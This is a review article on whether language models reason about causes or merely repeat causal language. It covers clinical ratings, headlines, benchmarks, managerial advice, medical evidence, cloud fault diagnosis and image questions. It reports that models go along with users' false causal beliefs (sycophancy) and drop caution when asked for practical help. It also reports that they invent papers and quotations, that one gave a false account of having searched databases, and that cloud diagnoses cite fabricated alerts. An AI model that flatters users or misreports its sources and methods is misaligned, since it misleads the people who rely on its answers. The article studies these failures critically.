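In the 2025 study, Carro and colleagues gave 1,000 lists of patients, each with a ΔP of zero, to OpenAI's GPT-4o-Mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The lists covered four kinds of treatment: invented ones such as "Glimber" for a disorder called "Drizzlemorn", placeholders such as "treatment A", alternative medicine such as acupuncture, and established drugs such as paracetamol. The researchers prompted each model to act as a doctor or medical researcher and rate the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100, with 50 meaning "quite effective". Each model rated every list ten times.

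| Model | Median rating | Mean rating | Share of zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 75 | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50 | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50 | 33.1 | 20.5% |

Background knowledge can't explain the results as a whole, because the models rated invented and placeholder treatments no lower than real ones, and if anything slightly higher. It does make a positive rating for paracetamol defensible, since doctors know from other evidence that the drug lowers fevers.

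A stronger objection is that the ratings don't show that models are more gullible than people, because the study had no human participants and Carro and colleagues think existing results for people come from methods too different for a fair comparison. They also suggest that models may avoid extreme numbers, and the correct answer was the lowest number available. The scale also has no values for harmful treatments, so a judge who is unsure whether a drug helps or harms, and who averages over the possibilities, will give a rating somewhat above zero. That might justify a rating of 10, but hardly one of 75.

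The prompt also required a bare number, so the model had to compare two recovery rates across as many as 100 patients without writing down any counts. In the one list that the paper prints in full, 13 of the 26 patients who took the medicine recovered, as did 3 of the 6 who did not. A model that reported only the recovery rate among treated patients would answer 50. The list also opens with 13 consecutive patients who took the medicine and recovered, and Carro and colleagues suggest that early successes might raise ratings. The study is therefore good evidence that these models gave unwarranted ratings when they had to answer at once, but weaker evidence for its broader conclusion that they merely reproduce causal language.

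All three models are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on their successors. The closest recent work, *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), uses other tasks but does include human participants. It reports that models inferred unsupported relationships more often than the participants did.

In the 2024 version of the project, Carro and colleagues also tested models on superstitions, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings bad luck. They gave the models two invented testimonies for each superstition. In one, the misfortune came before its supposed cause, and in the other an ordinary explanation was available. When asked how likely the outcome was given the cause, GPT-4o-Mini averaged 57 out of 100, Claude 27 and Gemini 14. These ratings are harder to interpret because misfortunes also happen to people who have never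 broken a mirror, so a model could deny any causal link and still rate bad luck as fairly likely.

### Headlines about meaningless correlations

People ask chatbots to summarise research more often than to rate a drug from a list of patients. In *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2024) collected 100 abstracts about correlations from a website that specialises in absurd ones. One abstract correlated UFO sightings in Utah with the number of patents granted in the United States. The same three models wrote a newspaper headline for each abstract, and the researchers counted the headlines that claimed a cause, including those softened with "may" or "might". These made up 35% of GPT-4o-Mini's headlines and 34% of Gemini's, and Claude had the lowest share. In an earlier study, 22% of press releases written by people exaggerated a correlation into a cause.

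Carro and colleagues then changed the prompt so that the user, posing as a journalist, mistakenly called the finding causal. All three models wrote causal headlines more often. GPT-4o-Mini had the largest increase, which the researchers put at 17%, and the other two had moderate increases. Claude still wrote causal headlines less often than the other two models had under the original prompt. For an abstract about Will Smith films and electricity generation in Kosovo, one headline called the films "The Surprising Force Behind Kosovo's Electricity Surge".

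Researchers call this tendency to go along with a user's beliefs sycophancy. It is a particular problem for causal explanations because people who ask why something happened often put their own theory in the question. If the answer matches that theory, they may take it as independent support.

In the 2024 version of the project, Carro and colleagues report a larger run with 1,000 abstracts, which gave similar rates of causal headlines: 35.4% for GPT-4o-Mini, 28.9% for Gemini and 17.5% for Claude. Some of the abstracts stated that correlation does not imply causation. GPT-4o-Mini wrote causal headlines slightly more often for those abstracts than for ones that used causal language. Claude, by contrast, described the finding as a correlation more often when the abstract contained the warning (85.7% of headlines) than when it used causal language (71.7%).

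The prompt asked for something "catchy and engaging", which invites exaggeration, and the abstracts were already jokes. A headline in which an internet meme blows up Fiji's wind power is probably a pun. The headlines show how readily a model will write a causal claim. The model might withdraw many of these claims if asked whether they were true, but newspaper readers can't ask it.

### Reading order as cause

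One reason models infer causes from coincidences may be the order in which causes and effects appear in their training text. Writers often put the cause first, as in "smoking causes cancer". In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) checked 40 familiar causal relations in the Pile, a large collection of training text. When cause and effect appeared close together, the cause came first 60.77% of the time. A model that treats the first thing mentioned as the cause would be right more often than not.

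To test whether models learn this shortcut, Joshi and colleagues invented 100 events, identified only by number, and further trained Meta's Llama 2 on sentences about which of two events happened first. Because the events were invented, the model could not have memorised any facts about them. The researchers then compared the probabilities the model assigned to three claims about each pair: that the earlier event caused the later one, that the later event caused the earlier one, and that neither caused the other. Random guessing would pick each claim a third of the time.

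In one version of the training text, the earlier event always came first in the sentence, as in "event 67 preceded event 71". The model then chose the earlier event as the cause in 92.59% of cases when the test wording also put it first ("event 67 causes event 71"), but in only 1.85% when the wording was reversed ("event 71 is caused by event 67"). In another version, the training sentences named the later event first ("event 71 followed event 67"), and the results flipped to 0% and 100%, respectively. The model had learned which number comes first in a sentence and almost nothing about time or causation. After training on "event 67 preceded event 71", it would even accept "event 67 is caused by event 71".

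Versions of Llama 2 with up to ten times as many parameters did no better. Reversing the order in a tenth of the sentences made the model rely on position much less. But once the order was fully mixed, another error appeared. The model tended to conclude that one event caused another merely because it happened earlier (the post hoc fallacy), and larger models did so more often.

The pairs in this last test were causes and effects in the invented world, so the model's conclusions were true. They were still unwarranted because the training sentences gave only the timing, and checking the answers against the facts would not have revealed this. The fallacy weakened when Joshi and colleagues added explicit statements about which events did and did not cause which. The model then usually chose "neither" for pairs without such a statement.

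These experiments measure what a model learned in training by the probability it assigns to the last word of a sentence. A chatbot that has the relevant text in front of it might do better. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025) compared answers to the same question in active and passive form. The answers were largely consistent when the question had the causal link in the right direction, but much less so when it reversed the link. A user can reword a question this way with almost no effort, and a changed answer is a reason to doubt the explanation.

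### When the story contradicts what usually happens

*Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) found that the order in which events are told also matters when the model can read the whole story. In one story, a charity fundraiser was possible because of a wine tasting, which took place because of an art exhibition. The causes are explicit, but the events are told in reverse order. OpenAI's GPT-4o did very well on stories told from cause to effect and worse on those told in reverse, especially long ones. People could follow the stories. Researchers who had not seen the intended order worked it out in 98% of a sample of 100 stories.

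A second shortcut is to answer from memory and ignore the story. Yamin and colleagues wrote stories with unusual links, such as one in which a stressful job costs a woman her sleep and the lack of sleep makes her cheerful. They also assembled stories from real sentences in CauseNet, a database of causal claims from the web, and separated cases in which the model found the link typical from cases in which it found it atypical. Accuracy on the real sentences depended heavily on this difference:

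| How the model answered | Typical link | Atypical link |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 90.9% | 52.1% |
| After reasoning step by step | 89.2% | 57.6% |
| By first listing every causal link in the story | 97.9% | 93.2% |

In the last row, the model only wrote out the chain of causes, and the researchers took the answer from it. The model could evidently identify what the story said. But when they gave GPT-4o both its chain and the original story and asked it to answer, the advantage on backward stories disappeared. Yamin and colleagues suspect that building the chain makes the model work through the whole text, while a direct question about two events lets it rely on the shortcut. Comparing a model's answer with its own list of causal links may therefore expose some errors.

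Some of the answers marked wrong may be defensible. For example, one chain from CauseNet leads from stream bank erosion to higher prices, and a reader could accept every step yet hesitate to say that erosion causes higher prices. This doubt does not affect the comparison between forward and backward stories, because the chains were alike and only the order in which the events were told changed.

People usually ask for an explanation when something looks odd, so the shortcut of preferring the typical cause makes a model least reliable when an explanation is most needed. The model's answer will also sound right to the person asking.

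### From correlations to a causal graph

Jin and colleagues removed stories and background knowledge altogether. Their 2023 test, Corr2Cause, refers to variables only by letters and asks whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. An item made from their templates looks like this:

> A, B and C form a closed system. A correlates with C. B correlates with C. A is independent of B.
>
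> Hypothesis: A directly causes C.

The hypothesis follows. "Closed" means that there are no hidden variables. A and C correlate, and so do B and C, so each of these pairs must be connected. If C caused both A and B, or lay between them in a chain, A and B would also correlate, but they don't. A and B must therefore both cause C.

Suppose instead that A and B correlate but become independent once C is held fixed. The beach example has this pattern, with A as the kiosk, B as rescues and C as the weather. Three graphs fit: C may cause both A and B, or the chain may run from A through C to B, or from B through C to A. The claim "C directly causes B" holds in only two of them, so the correct answer is that it does not follow, even though hot weather does lead to rescues. Corr2Cause thus rewards causal caution, which means withholding causal claims that the evidence does not warrant.

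The 17 models that Jin and colleagues tested in 2023 did badly. GPT-4 was right on 64.60% of the items, while a program that always answered "does not follow" would have scored 84.77%. Only 20.92% of the causal claims that GPT-4 accepted followed from the correlations. Further training improved the results, but much of the gain disappeared when the wording changed. The best model reached 94.74 on F1, a measure that combines the share of accepted claims that are correct with the share of correct claims that are accepted. Its score fell to 55.45 when the researchers paraphrased the hypotheses and to 67.87 when they changed the letters that stood for the variables.

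Models that reason at length before answering have made these results outdated. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 without further training. Their prompt described the PC algorithm, a standard method for finding causal graphs that works much like the argument above. The prompt's steps were to find which variables are directly connected, look for common effects, determine the direction of as many other arrows as possible, and check whether the hypothesis holds in every remaining graph. In a second version, each step had its own prompt.

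| Model | F1 | Accepted claims that follow |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 29.08 | 20.92% |
| DeepSeek-R1, one prompt | 64.57 | 53.33% |
| o3-mini, one prompt | 66.28 | 70.19% |
| DeepSeek-R1, four prompts | 79.83 | 73.40% |
| o3-mini, four prompts | 83.83 | 90.91% |

Part of the improvement may come from the instructions, since the GPT-4 result comes from a prompt without them. Both newer models date from early 2025, so today's best models would probably score higher. *CausalDS* (2026), which tests causal reasoning in models acting as data scientists, gives some idea of how fast models are improving. In one of its rankings, GPT-6 came first with a pass rate of 96.1%, and its predecessor GPT-5.5 came eleventh with 81.0%.

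A high score on Corr2Cause does not show that a model's causal conclusions from real data are reliable. The items present correlations as certain and rule out hidden variables, whereas real correlations come from limited samples and hidden variables are common. If the first item above did not describe a closed system, a hidden confounder might explain the correlation between A and C, and the hypothesis would no longer follow.

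### One effect with two causes

People are not a particularly high standard in this area. Suppose that rain falls on half of all nights and a sprinkler runs on half, independently of each other. Each wets the lawn 80% of the time when it occurs, and something else, such as dew, would wet it on 10% of nights. In the morning the lawn is wet. If the sprinkler didn't run, it probably rained. If the sprinkler did run, rain is less likely, because the wet lawn already has an explanation. The chance of a wet lawn is 10% with neither cause, 82% with one, and 96.4% with both, so:

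P(rain | wet, no sprinkler) = 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.10) ≈ 0.89

P(rain | wet, sprinkler) = 0.964 / (0.964 + 0.82) ≈ 0.54

This drop of 35 percentage points is called explaining away. But before anyone looks at the lawn, news about the sprinkler should not change the estimate for rain, because the two are independent.

People tend to get both judgements wrong. They lower their estimate of one cause too little when a second turns up (weak "explaining away"), and they treat independent causes as if one made the other more likely. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared more than 20 models with 48 students from an earlier experiment. In a cover story about sociology, for example, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each caused high social mobility. Explaining away lowered the students' estimates by only about 10 points. Most models showed a larger drop,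 and most also kept the two causes independent, as the theory requires, though a minority erred as people do.

The researchers then replaced the meaningful names with random strings of characters and added irrelevant sentences. The irrelevant text weakened explaining away in many models and made more of them link the independent causes, though still less than people do. Letting the models reason step by step reversed most of the loss. Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed under any of these conditions. Models seem to have improved rapidly since an earlier comparison by Dettki, Lake and colleagues, *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025). It tested four models, and none showed the complete pattern of explaining away. The oldest, GPT-3.5, treated the independent causes as linked even more than people did.

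The comparison is only limited evidence that the models reasoned better than the students. The task gave no probabilities, so only the pattern of estimates across questions could be right or wrong. The students also seem to have allowed for causes that the story didn't mention, which is sensible in real life. If something unmentioned may have raised social mobility, low interest in religion explains less of it. Dettki and colleagues point out that the prompt did not say whether to ignore such factors, and that models that stick closely to the stated rules may do badly where uncertainty is unavoidable. The students answered with a slider that started at 50, which could also have drawn their estimates towards the middle.

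These results are consistent with the poor performance on patient lists. Dettki and colleagues told the models what caused what and asked what followed, whereas Carro and colleagues asked whether there was a cause at all. A model can be good at the first task and bad at the second, in which case it may reason correctly from a false causal claim, including one that the user supplied.

### Causal parrots

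In 2023, Matej Zečević and colleagues called language models "causal parrots" and argued that they do well on causal benchmarks only because their training text already states the answers. A few months earlier, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues had been more hopeful. According to Joshi and colleagues' summary of that work, GPT-4 outperformed all existing methods on several kinds of causal task, such as identifying which of two variables causes the other, answering counterfactual questions, and deciding which causes of a particular event were necessary or sufficient. Its accuracy on the counterfactual questions was 92%.

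The case that models can reason about causes rests partly on the variety of questions they answer, since a stored general fact isn't enough to identify which of several causes was necessary in a particular story. Sceptics can reply that common sense, which models also learn from text, would be enough for many of the stories in these benchmarks. *Caliper* (2026) explains that such benchmarks can't settle the dispute because every question contains both a causal structure and everyday words, and a model may be responding to either.

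The two views predict different results when the wording of a problem changes. If models only recite, they should fail on invented events and meaningless names, and they should give the commonly believed answer even in cases where it is wrong. Models that can reason from the causal structure should give the same answers when the names change.

Results from older models mostly support the sceptics. Llama 2 learned little about the causes of events identified only by number. Even when the text said that one event would not have happened without the other, it picked the right causal claim in 28.70% of cases, less than the third expected from guessing. GPT-4 failed on Corr2Cause, where the variables are letters, and GPT-4o often chose typical causes over the ones in the story it was given.

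Newer results are hard to explain by recitation alone. No training text describes the causes of a variable named with ten random characters, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned about such variables as it did about the economy. o3-mini did well with lettered variables. It may have been reciting a method, since textbooks describe the PC algorithm and the prompt outlined it, but applying a known method correctly to new data is a large part of what people mean by reasoning. Joshi and colleagues also mention an experiment in which Andrew Lampinen and others trained models from scratch and found that the models could learn strategies for working out causes and apply them to unfamiliar causal structures.

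*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tests more directly whether models recite, using 40 well-established findings about the effects of policies and similar changes. The test assumes that models that recite should do better on findings that other researchers cite more often. Across four models and 8,000 answers, the number of citations made no detectable difference. One of the hardest cases was a famous experiment in which day-care centres introduced fines for parents who collected their children late, and lateness increased. The models got this right only 39% of the time.

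He concludes that the models have learned such findings but fail to use them when they conflict with intuition. The evidence for this is thin. All 40 findings were prominent enough that they were probably in the models' training data, so citation counts may have had little predictive value. The errors on day-care fines also fit a modified version of the parrot theory, in which models repeat the common belief that fines deter people, because that belief appears in far more text than the experiment does. When models had to predict the direction of the effect, they were about equally accurate overall on the intuitive findings (68.2%) and the counter-intuitive ones (69%).

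Asking the models to think step by step raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on the intuitive findings but by 13.8 on the counter-intuitive ones. Repeating the question helped little, because a model that was wrong about a counter-intuitive finding tended to give the same wrong answer each time.

The differences between models were larger than any of these effects. On counter-intuitive findings where the model had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change, GPT-4.1 was right 43.2% of the time, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. GPT-5.2 was right 94.5% of the time.

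## Causal claims in advice, medicine and fault diagnosis

The questions about day-care fines and similar policies were directly about cause and effect. People at work usually ask models for something else, such as a plan for a meeting, papers to support a claim, or the name of a broken component. A model can answer such a request without checking whether the evidence supports the causal claim it contains.

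### Reasoning and caution

Causal reasoning means working out an effect from a known causal structure. A model given the causal graph for the beach and the rescue rates can calculate what forcing the kiosk open would do. Causal caution matters when the structure is unknown. A cautious model given only the rescue rates with the kiosk open and shut will not conclude that the kiosk causes rescues, and will explain why.

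Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, argues that caution comes before causal reasoning, because working out the direction of an effect is already a mistake if the evidence doesn't support any causal conclusion. Later results can expose a reasoning error that gives the wrong direction or number, but an organisation can act for years on a confident, unsupported claim, which may even be true, without testing it.

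A model can reason well but lack caution partly because most tests measure only reasoning. CLadder, a benchmark of about 10,000 problems, provides the causal graph and the probabilities in each question, so a model can do well without deciding whether the evidence is good enough. Corr2Cause rewards caution, but its questions are explicitly about whether a claim follows. Users may not raise that question, as when a manager asks how to present the benefits of AI to the board without asking whether there are any. Training may make models less cautious, since Sharma and colleagues, whom Okumura cites, found that users tend to prefer answers that match their expectations, and developers train models on such preferences. This may also explain why the headline writers went along with a journalist's false belief.

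### Advice to managers

Okumura wrote six scenarios in Japanese about organisations that had adopted generative AI. In each, some outcome changed along with AI use, but the evidence could not show that AI was responsible. Every scenario had an academic version and an advisory version. Two Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7), OpenAI's GPT 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered each version ten times in separate sessions, for a total of 480 answers. Two of the scenarios, in condensed form, were:

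| Scenario | Academic version | Advisory version |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce | Several global firms cut staff after introducing generative AI, and those that invested more cut more (a correlation of 0.61). Can one conclude that AI causes workforce reductions? | We want to propose generative AI to a management meeting as a way to cut staff. How should we structure the argument? |
| Report writing | Consultants at one firm wrote reports in 40% less time after adopting generative AI, a statistically significant change. Does this show that AI improves efficiency? | Report writing took 40% less time at a consulting firm that introduced generative AI. We are considering it for our company. How should we judge this? |

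Claude Opus 4.7 graded all the answers from 0 to 3. An answer that simply asserted the causal link got 0, one with a vague reservation such as "please consider carefully" got 1, and one that named a specific alternative, such as a confounder or reverse causation, got 2. A 3 required explaining what was missing, such as a control group. Okumura counted answers graded 2 or 3 as cautious.

In a second experiment, the models answered the advisory versions again and then received one more sentence: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." The table shows the share of cautious answers.

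| Model | Academic | Advisory | Advisory, after the request to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

In the second experiment, when a model's first answer lacked caution, the request restored it in 71.4% of cases for Gemini and 100% for GPT 5.5, with the Claude models in between. Okumura concludes that the models can be cautious but suppress that caution when a user wants practical help.

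The recovery does show that the models have the ability. The drop between the first two columns is harder to interpret, because the advisory versions of five scenarios, including the workforce one, contain no data. Each session was separate, so the model in the workforce scenario never saw the correlation of 0.61 and could not have mistaken it for a cause. Okumura left the figures out to change only the context of the question, but this also changed the evidence. In these five scenarios, the models failed to question an assumption in the user's request, which is a lesser fault than misreading data and sometimes hardly a fault at all. In one scenario, for example, a supervisor has ordered a department to adopt AI and an employee asks how to plan it. A good answer need not discuss confounders.

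Only the report-writing scenario gives the 40% figure in both versions, so it is the only comparison with similar evidence on both sides. There, both Claude models and GPT 5.5 showed no drop in caution. They were cautious in all ten advisory answers, while Gemini was cautious in four. In the other five scenarios, the four models together were cautious in 1 of 200 advisory answers. However, "How should we judge this?" invites doubt, unlike a request for a sales pitch. A version that gave the 40% figure and asked for a pitch would show whether the data or the open question kept the models cautious.

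The request to reconsider may also give away the expected answer. It mentions causal relationships, as did the instruction that opened every academic version. The models were therefore most cautious in the two conditions where the user told them to think about causes. Okumura did not try a neutral request such as "please think again". Withholding judgement was also the right answer in all six scenarios, so a model that recited "correlation is not causation" whenever anyone mentioned causes would have scored well. A better test would include some scenarios with strong evidence, such as a randomised trial, where refusing to name a cause would be wrong.

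The study used only six scenarios, all on one subject and in one language, and repeating each prompt ten times does not make up for that. The results may not carry over to medicine or finance. A smaller concern is that Opus graded its own answers along with the others. The only human check was by Okumura, who graded 50 of Opus's advisory answers and agreed with its grades on 90%.

The study is still good evidence that when someone asks these models for help acting on a causal assumption, their answers rarely include doubts about it, although the models can readily produce such doubts on request. So the follow-up question is worth asking, either to the same model or, as Okumura suggests, to a separate one that audits the advice.

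### Medical claims and their sources

Models should be more careful when asked for evidence than when asked for a plan. In *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models*, Ahmed, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether published research supported 17 causal claims, for example that poor circulation in the leg veins causes chronic foot ulcers. The claims came from an analysis of repeat emergency visits by people with diabetes. Four clinicians had assessed the claims, of which 11 counted as supported and six as unsupported. A model that answered "yes" had to cite three papers, with a link, title, abstract and supporting quotation for each. Two people then checked the answers.

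| Model | Correct verdicts (of 17) | Papers cited | Papers that exist | Papers that support the claim | Genuine supporting quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 | 42 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13 | 45 | 14 | 11 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 48 | 26 | 18 | 1 |
| Gemini Pro | 12 | 48 | 28 | 21 | 1 |
| Gemini Flash | 12 | 48 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen | 12 | 46 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral | 12 | 46 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
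| GPT-4o | 9 | 46 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

Most of these models accepted all 11 supported claims but rejected only one to three of the six unsupported ones, so they did only slightly better than always answering "yes". GPT-4o also did poorly on the supported claims, accepting only about half of them.

The evidence the models gave was much less reliable than their verdicts. Of the 369 papers they cited, 103 exist (28%) and 67 support the claim (18%). Only one of the abstracts was genuine. Llama had the most accurate verdicts, but only one of its 42 papers supported the claim. Mistral got 12 verdicts right and invented all 46 of its papers. A paper that doesn't exist cannot be the reason for a verdict, so Mistral's citations gave readers no good reason to trust even its correct answers.

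Of the 36 real papers that did not support the claim, seven reported only an association, so confusing correlation with causation explains few of these cases.

The prompt probably made the verdicts look worse than they should. It described each model as a medical researcher "trying to provide evidence for the hypothesis", which encourages a "yes". The question was also whether supporting evidence exists, and a paper may support a claim that clinicians reject. With only six unsupported claims, one different answer changes a model's rejection rate by 17 percentage points. The models are also old, and several couldn't search the web, so they had to recite abstracts from memory. A current model with a search tool should invent far fewer papers, though it could still cite real ones that don't support the claim.

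When a model answered "no", it had to explain how it had searched. DeepSeek-V3 described searching PubMed, a database of medical papers, and Google Scholar, but when asked separately, it answered that it does not retrieve outside documents. These descriptions are self-explanations, and this one was apparently false, yet Ahmed and colleagues treat them as evidence of how the models worked. Gemini Pro rejected a claim about high blood fats and vaccination on the grounds that age, other illnesses and use of healthcare could explain why the two go together. This reason is more useful because a doctor can assess it without knowing whether Gemini searched for anything.

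### Faults in cloud software

Researchers can know the true cause of a failure in cloud software if they create the fault themselves. Large online services consist of many programs that call one another, so a fault in one sets off alerts in others. Riddell and colleagues used 300 deliberate faults in two such systems. They gave six openly available models the alerts, along with either a full map of the system or tools for exploring it. In each of 48,000 runs, a model proposed three ranked explanations, which had to identify the faulty component, the type of fault, and the route by which it had spread.

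Even the best model, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters, identified both the faulty component and the type of fault with its first explanation in only 31% of cases on the smaller system and 3.5% on the larger one. Guessing would have been right in about 2% and 0.1% of cases.

Riddell and colleagues do not report how often a correct diagnosis rested on wrong reasoning, but their figures imply a minimum. They checked whether each proposed route followed connections that exist on the map. On the smaller system, with the full map in front of it, Qwen's first explanation was correct in 31% of cases and had a possible route in only 15%. Even if every possible route belonged to a correct diagnosis, the share of correct diagnoses with an impossible route would be at least:

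(0.31 − 0.15) / 0.31 ≈ 0.52

A smaller Qwen model that explored the system with tools was correct in 27% of cases but gave a possible route in only 1%, so more than nine in ten of its correct diagnoses came with an impossible route. It consulted the map in fewer than a quarter of its runs, so it must often have guessed. Some of the impossible routes may be slips in notation, such as a skipped step. But the true share of wrong explanations could also be higher, because a possible route is not necessarily the one the fault took.

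Riddell and colleagues had GPT-5 check 3,073 runs for 16 types of reasoning failure, and it found about five failures per run. According to the University of Waterloo's summary of the study, *LLM reasoning failures in cloud root cause analysis*, the most common were fabricated evidence, such as an alert that was not in the list, and evidence too weak for the conclusion. Other failures were better predictors of a wrong diagnosis. Models that settled on one hypothesis too early, chose evidence arbitrarily, repeated steps without making progress or kept a belief despite contrary evidence were at least 45% less likely to be correct. These failures may not have caused the wrong answers, since a difficult fault could lead to both.

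Newer models are far better at finding the culprit. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, tested models on 500 faults, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the faulty service in 90.0% of cases. This is an easier task than the earlier one because the model did not have to name the type of fault. Lu and colleagues also worked out the route that each fault had taken and compared its links, E*, with the links the model reported, E:

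Edge F1 = 2 × |E ∩ E*| / (|E| + |E*|)

The score is 1 when the two sets are identical and 0 when they share nothing. If the true route has three links and the model reports three, two of them correct, the score is 4/6, or 0.67. Claude also averaged 0.67 in the cases where it named the right service. A cheaper Qwen model running in the same software named the right service less often, in 79.2% of cases, but averaged 0.66 when it did, so it explained how faults spread almost as well as Claude.

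An engineer who only has to restart the right service may not care about a missing link in the causal route, but someone deciding how to prevent the next failure needs that route. Lu and colleagues cite similar results from another benchmark, OpenRCA 2.0, where models found a correct service in 76.0% of cases but followed a verified route in only 61.5%.

Automatic grading can hide such errors. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) describes an incident where file uploads failed because of a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. The model correctly named file upload as the affected component but blamed a generic problem with a "backend service, API, or database". It still scored highly because the grading method counted words shared with the correct answer. Incident descriptions often take the form "A due to B", where A is what users noticed. A model can copy A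 from the incident report and score well with any B.

### What could have exposed the errors

More data of the same kind would not have helped Okumura's managers. If a thousand more firms showed the same correlation between AI investment and staff cuts, differences in firm size and industry could still explain it. The consulting firm would need a comparison, for instance with teams that changed their working methods at the same time but did not adopt AI. Without such data, nobody knows whether AI reduced the time spent writing reports. An incautious answer is therefore unwarranted, though it may not be spurious. The manager can at least learn from a cautious answer what data to collect.

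In the medical study, looking up the papers would have exposed most of the false evidence within minutes. Readers would have had to open the papers, not just check that the links worked, because about a third of the real papers did not support the claim. Even then, checking the evidence does not settle the medical question. Mistral's invented papers are a reason to ignore its argument, but most of the claims it accepted were true.

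Unlike either of these checks, a record of what failed first can rule out a cause completely. In one example that Riddell and colleagues gave their judge model, a database began saving its data in the background at 12:20. Memory and disk problems had begun at 12:15, so the save could not have caused them. The order of events cannot confirm a cause, though, and the order of the alerts may differ from the order of the failures if the monitoring detects some problems late.

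Extra data sometimes made the cloud diagnoses worse. When Riddell and colleagues removed the alerts about calls between programs, the share of correct diagnoses typically rose, by up to about 7 percentage points. The models had relied too heavily on those calls and missed other connections, such as two programs running on the same machine.

Current models also seem to check the order of events more reliably than they check the causal link. Lu and colleagues examined the 50 cases in which Claude named the wrong service. In 4% of them, Claude had failed to check whether the proposed cause came first, while in 54% it had never tested the connection through which the fault supposedly spread. In 86%, it had misread what a signal meant. This kind of error can make a program that calls another look like the source of a fault in the program it called. When Lu and colleagues added checks for such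 failures to systems running on two other models, accuracy rose by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points.

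## Causal explanations of images and video

A photograph shows a single moment, so it doesn't reveal which event came first, whereas a log of alerts tells an engineer at least roughly which fault did. People still ask vision-language models why things in photographs are the way they are, and the models nearly always give an answer.

### What a still image can show

In *SPATIALAB*, Wasi, Faisal and colleagues (2026) tested more than 25 models on 1,400 questions about cluttered real-world scenes. They describe a type of error in which the model gives a cause that the picture can't support. A model might say that an object is leaning "because the surface is slippery", or attribute a tilted shelf to an earthquake. A loose screw or a careless carpenter could have left the shelf at the same angle, so nothing in the picture favours the earthquake. These examples are illustrations, and Wasi and colleagues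 don't count how often such answers occur.

A picture can still be good evidence about causes. If a tilted shelf has a broken bracket under its low end, the bracket is the likely cause. If thin vases stand undisturbed on the shelf below, an earthquake is unlikely. In both cases the picture shows the present state, and general knowledge connects it to a past event. This doesn't work for causes that leave no visible trace, such as a dry but slippery floor. A cautious answer would describe what is visible, name one or two likely causes, and suggest a way to decide between them, such as checking the screws.

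Some causal questions depend almost entirely on what is visible. Whether a pile of blocks will fall, for example, depends mostly on the blocks' shapes and positions. *From Diagnosis to Improvement* (2025) gave models 888 computer-generated scenes of stacked objects, each shown from several viewpoints, and asked whether the stack would stay up. None of the openly available models was right more than 60% of the time, even though the images showed nearly all the evidence needed to answer.

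Some of the answers that Wasi and colleagues print contain real causal errors. One question asks which object makes a notebook on a desk inaccessible, and the correct answer, according to the answer key, is a mug of pens. All four models that answered in their own words named a chair. When the same models chose from a list that included both objects, Gemini 2.5 Flash and InternVL3.5-72B picked the mug, so the cause they gave changed with the format of the question.

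Another question is how a spectator in a blue jacket has a clear view of a stadium. GPT-5-mini answered that the spectator is standing on a raised walkway, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that the spectator is sitting in a wheelchair in the front row. These answers conflict, so a reader can tell without seeing the photograph that at least one of them relies on something that isn't there.

The scores should be interpreted with care. The best model matched the answer key on 40.93% of the open-ended questions, but people matched it on only 64.93%. Since people missed about a third of the answers, some questions probably have more than one defensible answer, for example when a chair and another object are both in the way.

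### Asking for the causal steps

A model that explains a scene fluently may not have worked out the steps that connect cause and effect. In *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning*, Hoang and Hasan (2026) tried to test this by asking for those steps separately. Their benchmark, CAGE, has 49,500 questions about 5,500 everyday photographs, with three questions per photograph for each of Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning. For a beach scene, an association question asks for the colour of an umbrella, an intervention question asks what a strong wind from the mountains would do to the umbrellas, and a counterfactual question asks how the scene would differ on a holiday weekend.

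Eight openly available models answered the questions for 500 of the photographs in two ways. In the text-only probe, they simply answered. In the chain-first probe, they had to write a causal chain before the answer to each intervention or counterfactual question, such as "strong wind → force on umbrellas → umbrellas topple". GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then scored the texts and chains from 0 to 10, with 0 for a missing chain. The Abstraction Gap compares the chains with the answers from the text-only probe:

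Abstraction Gap = (text score − chain score) / text score

A gap of 0 means that a model's chains are as good as its texts, and a gap near 1 means that it produced almost no usable chains. On counterfactual questions, for example, CogVLM2 scored 8.11 for text and 1.37 for chains, so its gap was (8.11 − 1.37) / 8.11 ≈ 0.83. Its gap on intervention questions was 0.93. The table gives averages over both kinds of question.

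| Model | Text score | Chain score | Abstraction Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 7.1 | 0.6 | 0.917 |
| CogVLM2 | 8.2 | 1.0 | 0.881 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 6.8 | 1.1 | 0.843 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 6.9 | 2.1 | 0.700 |
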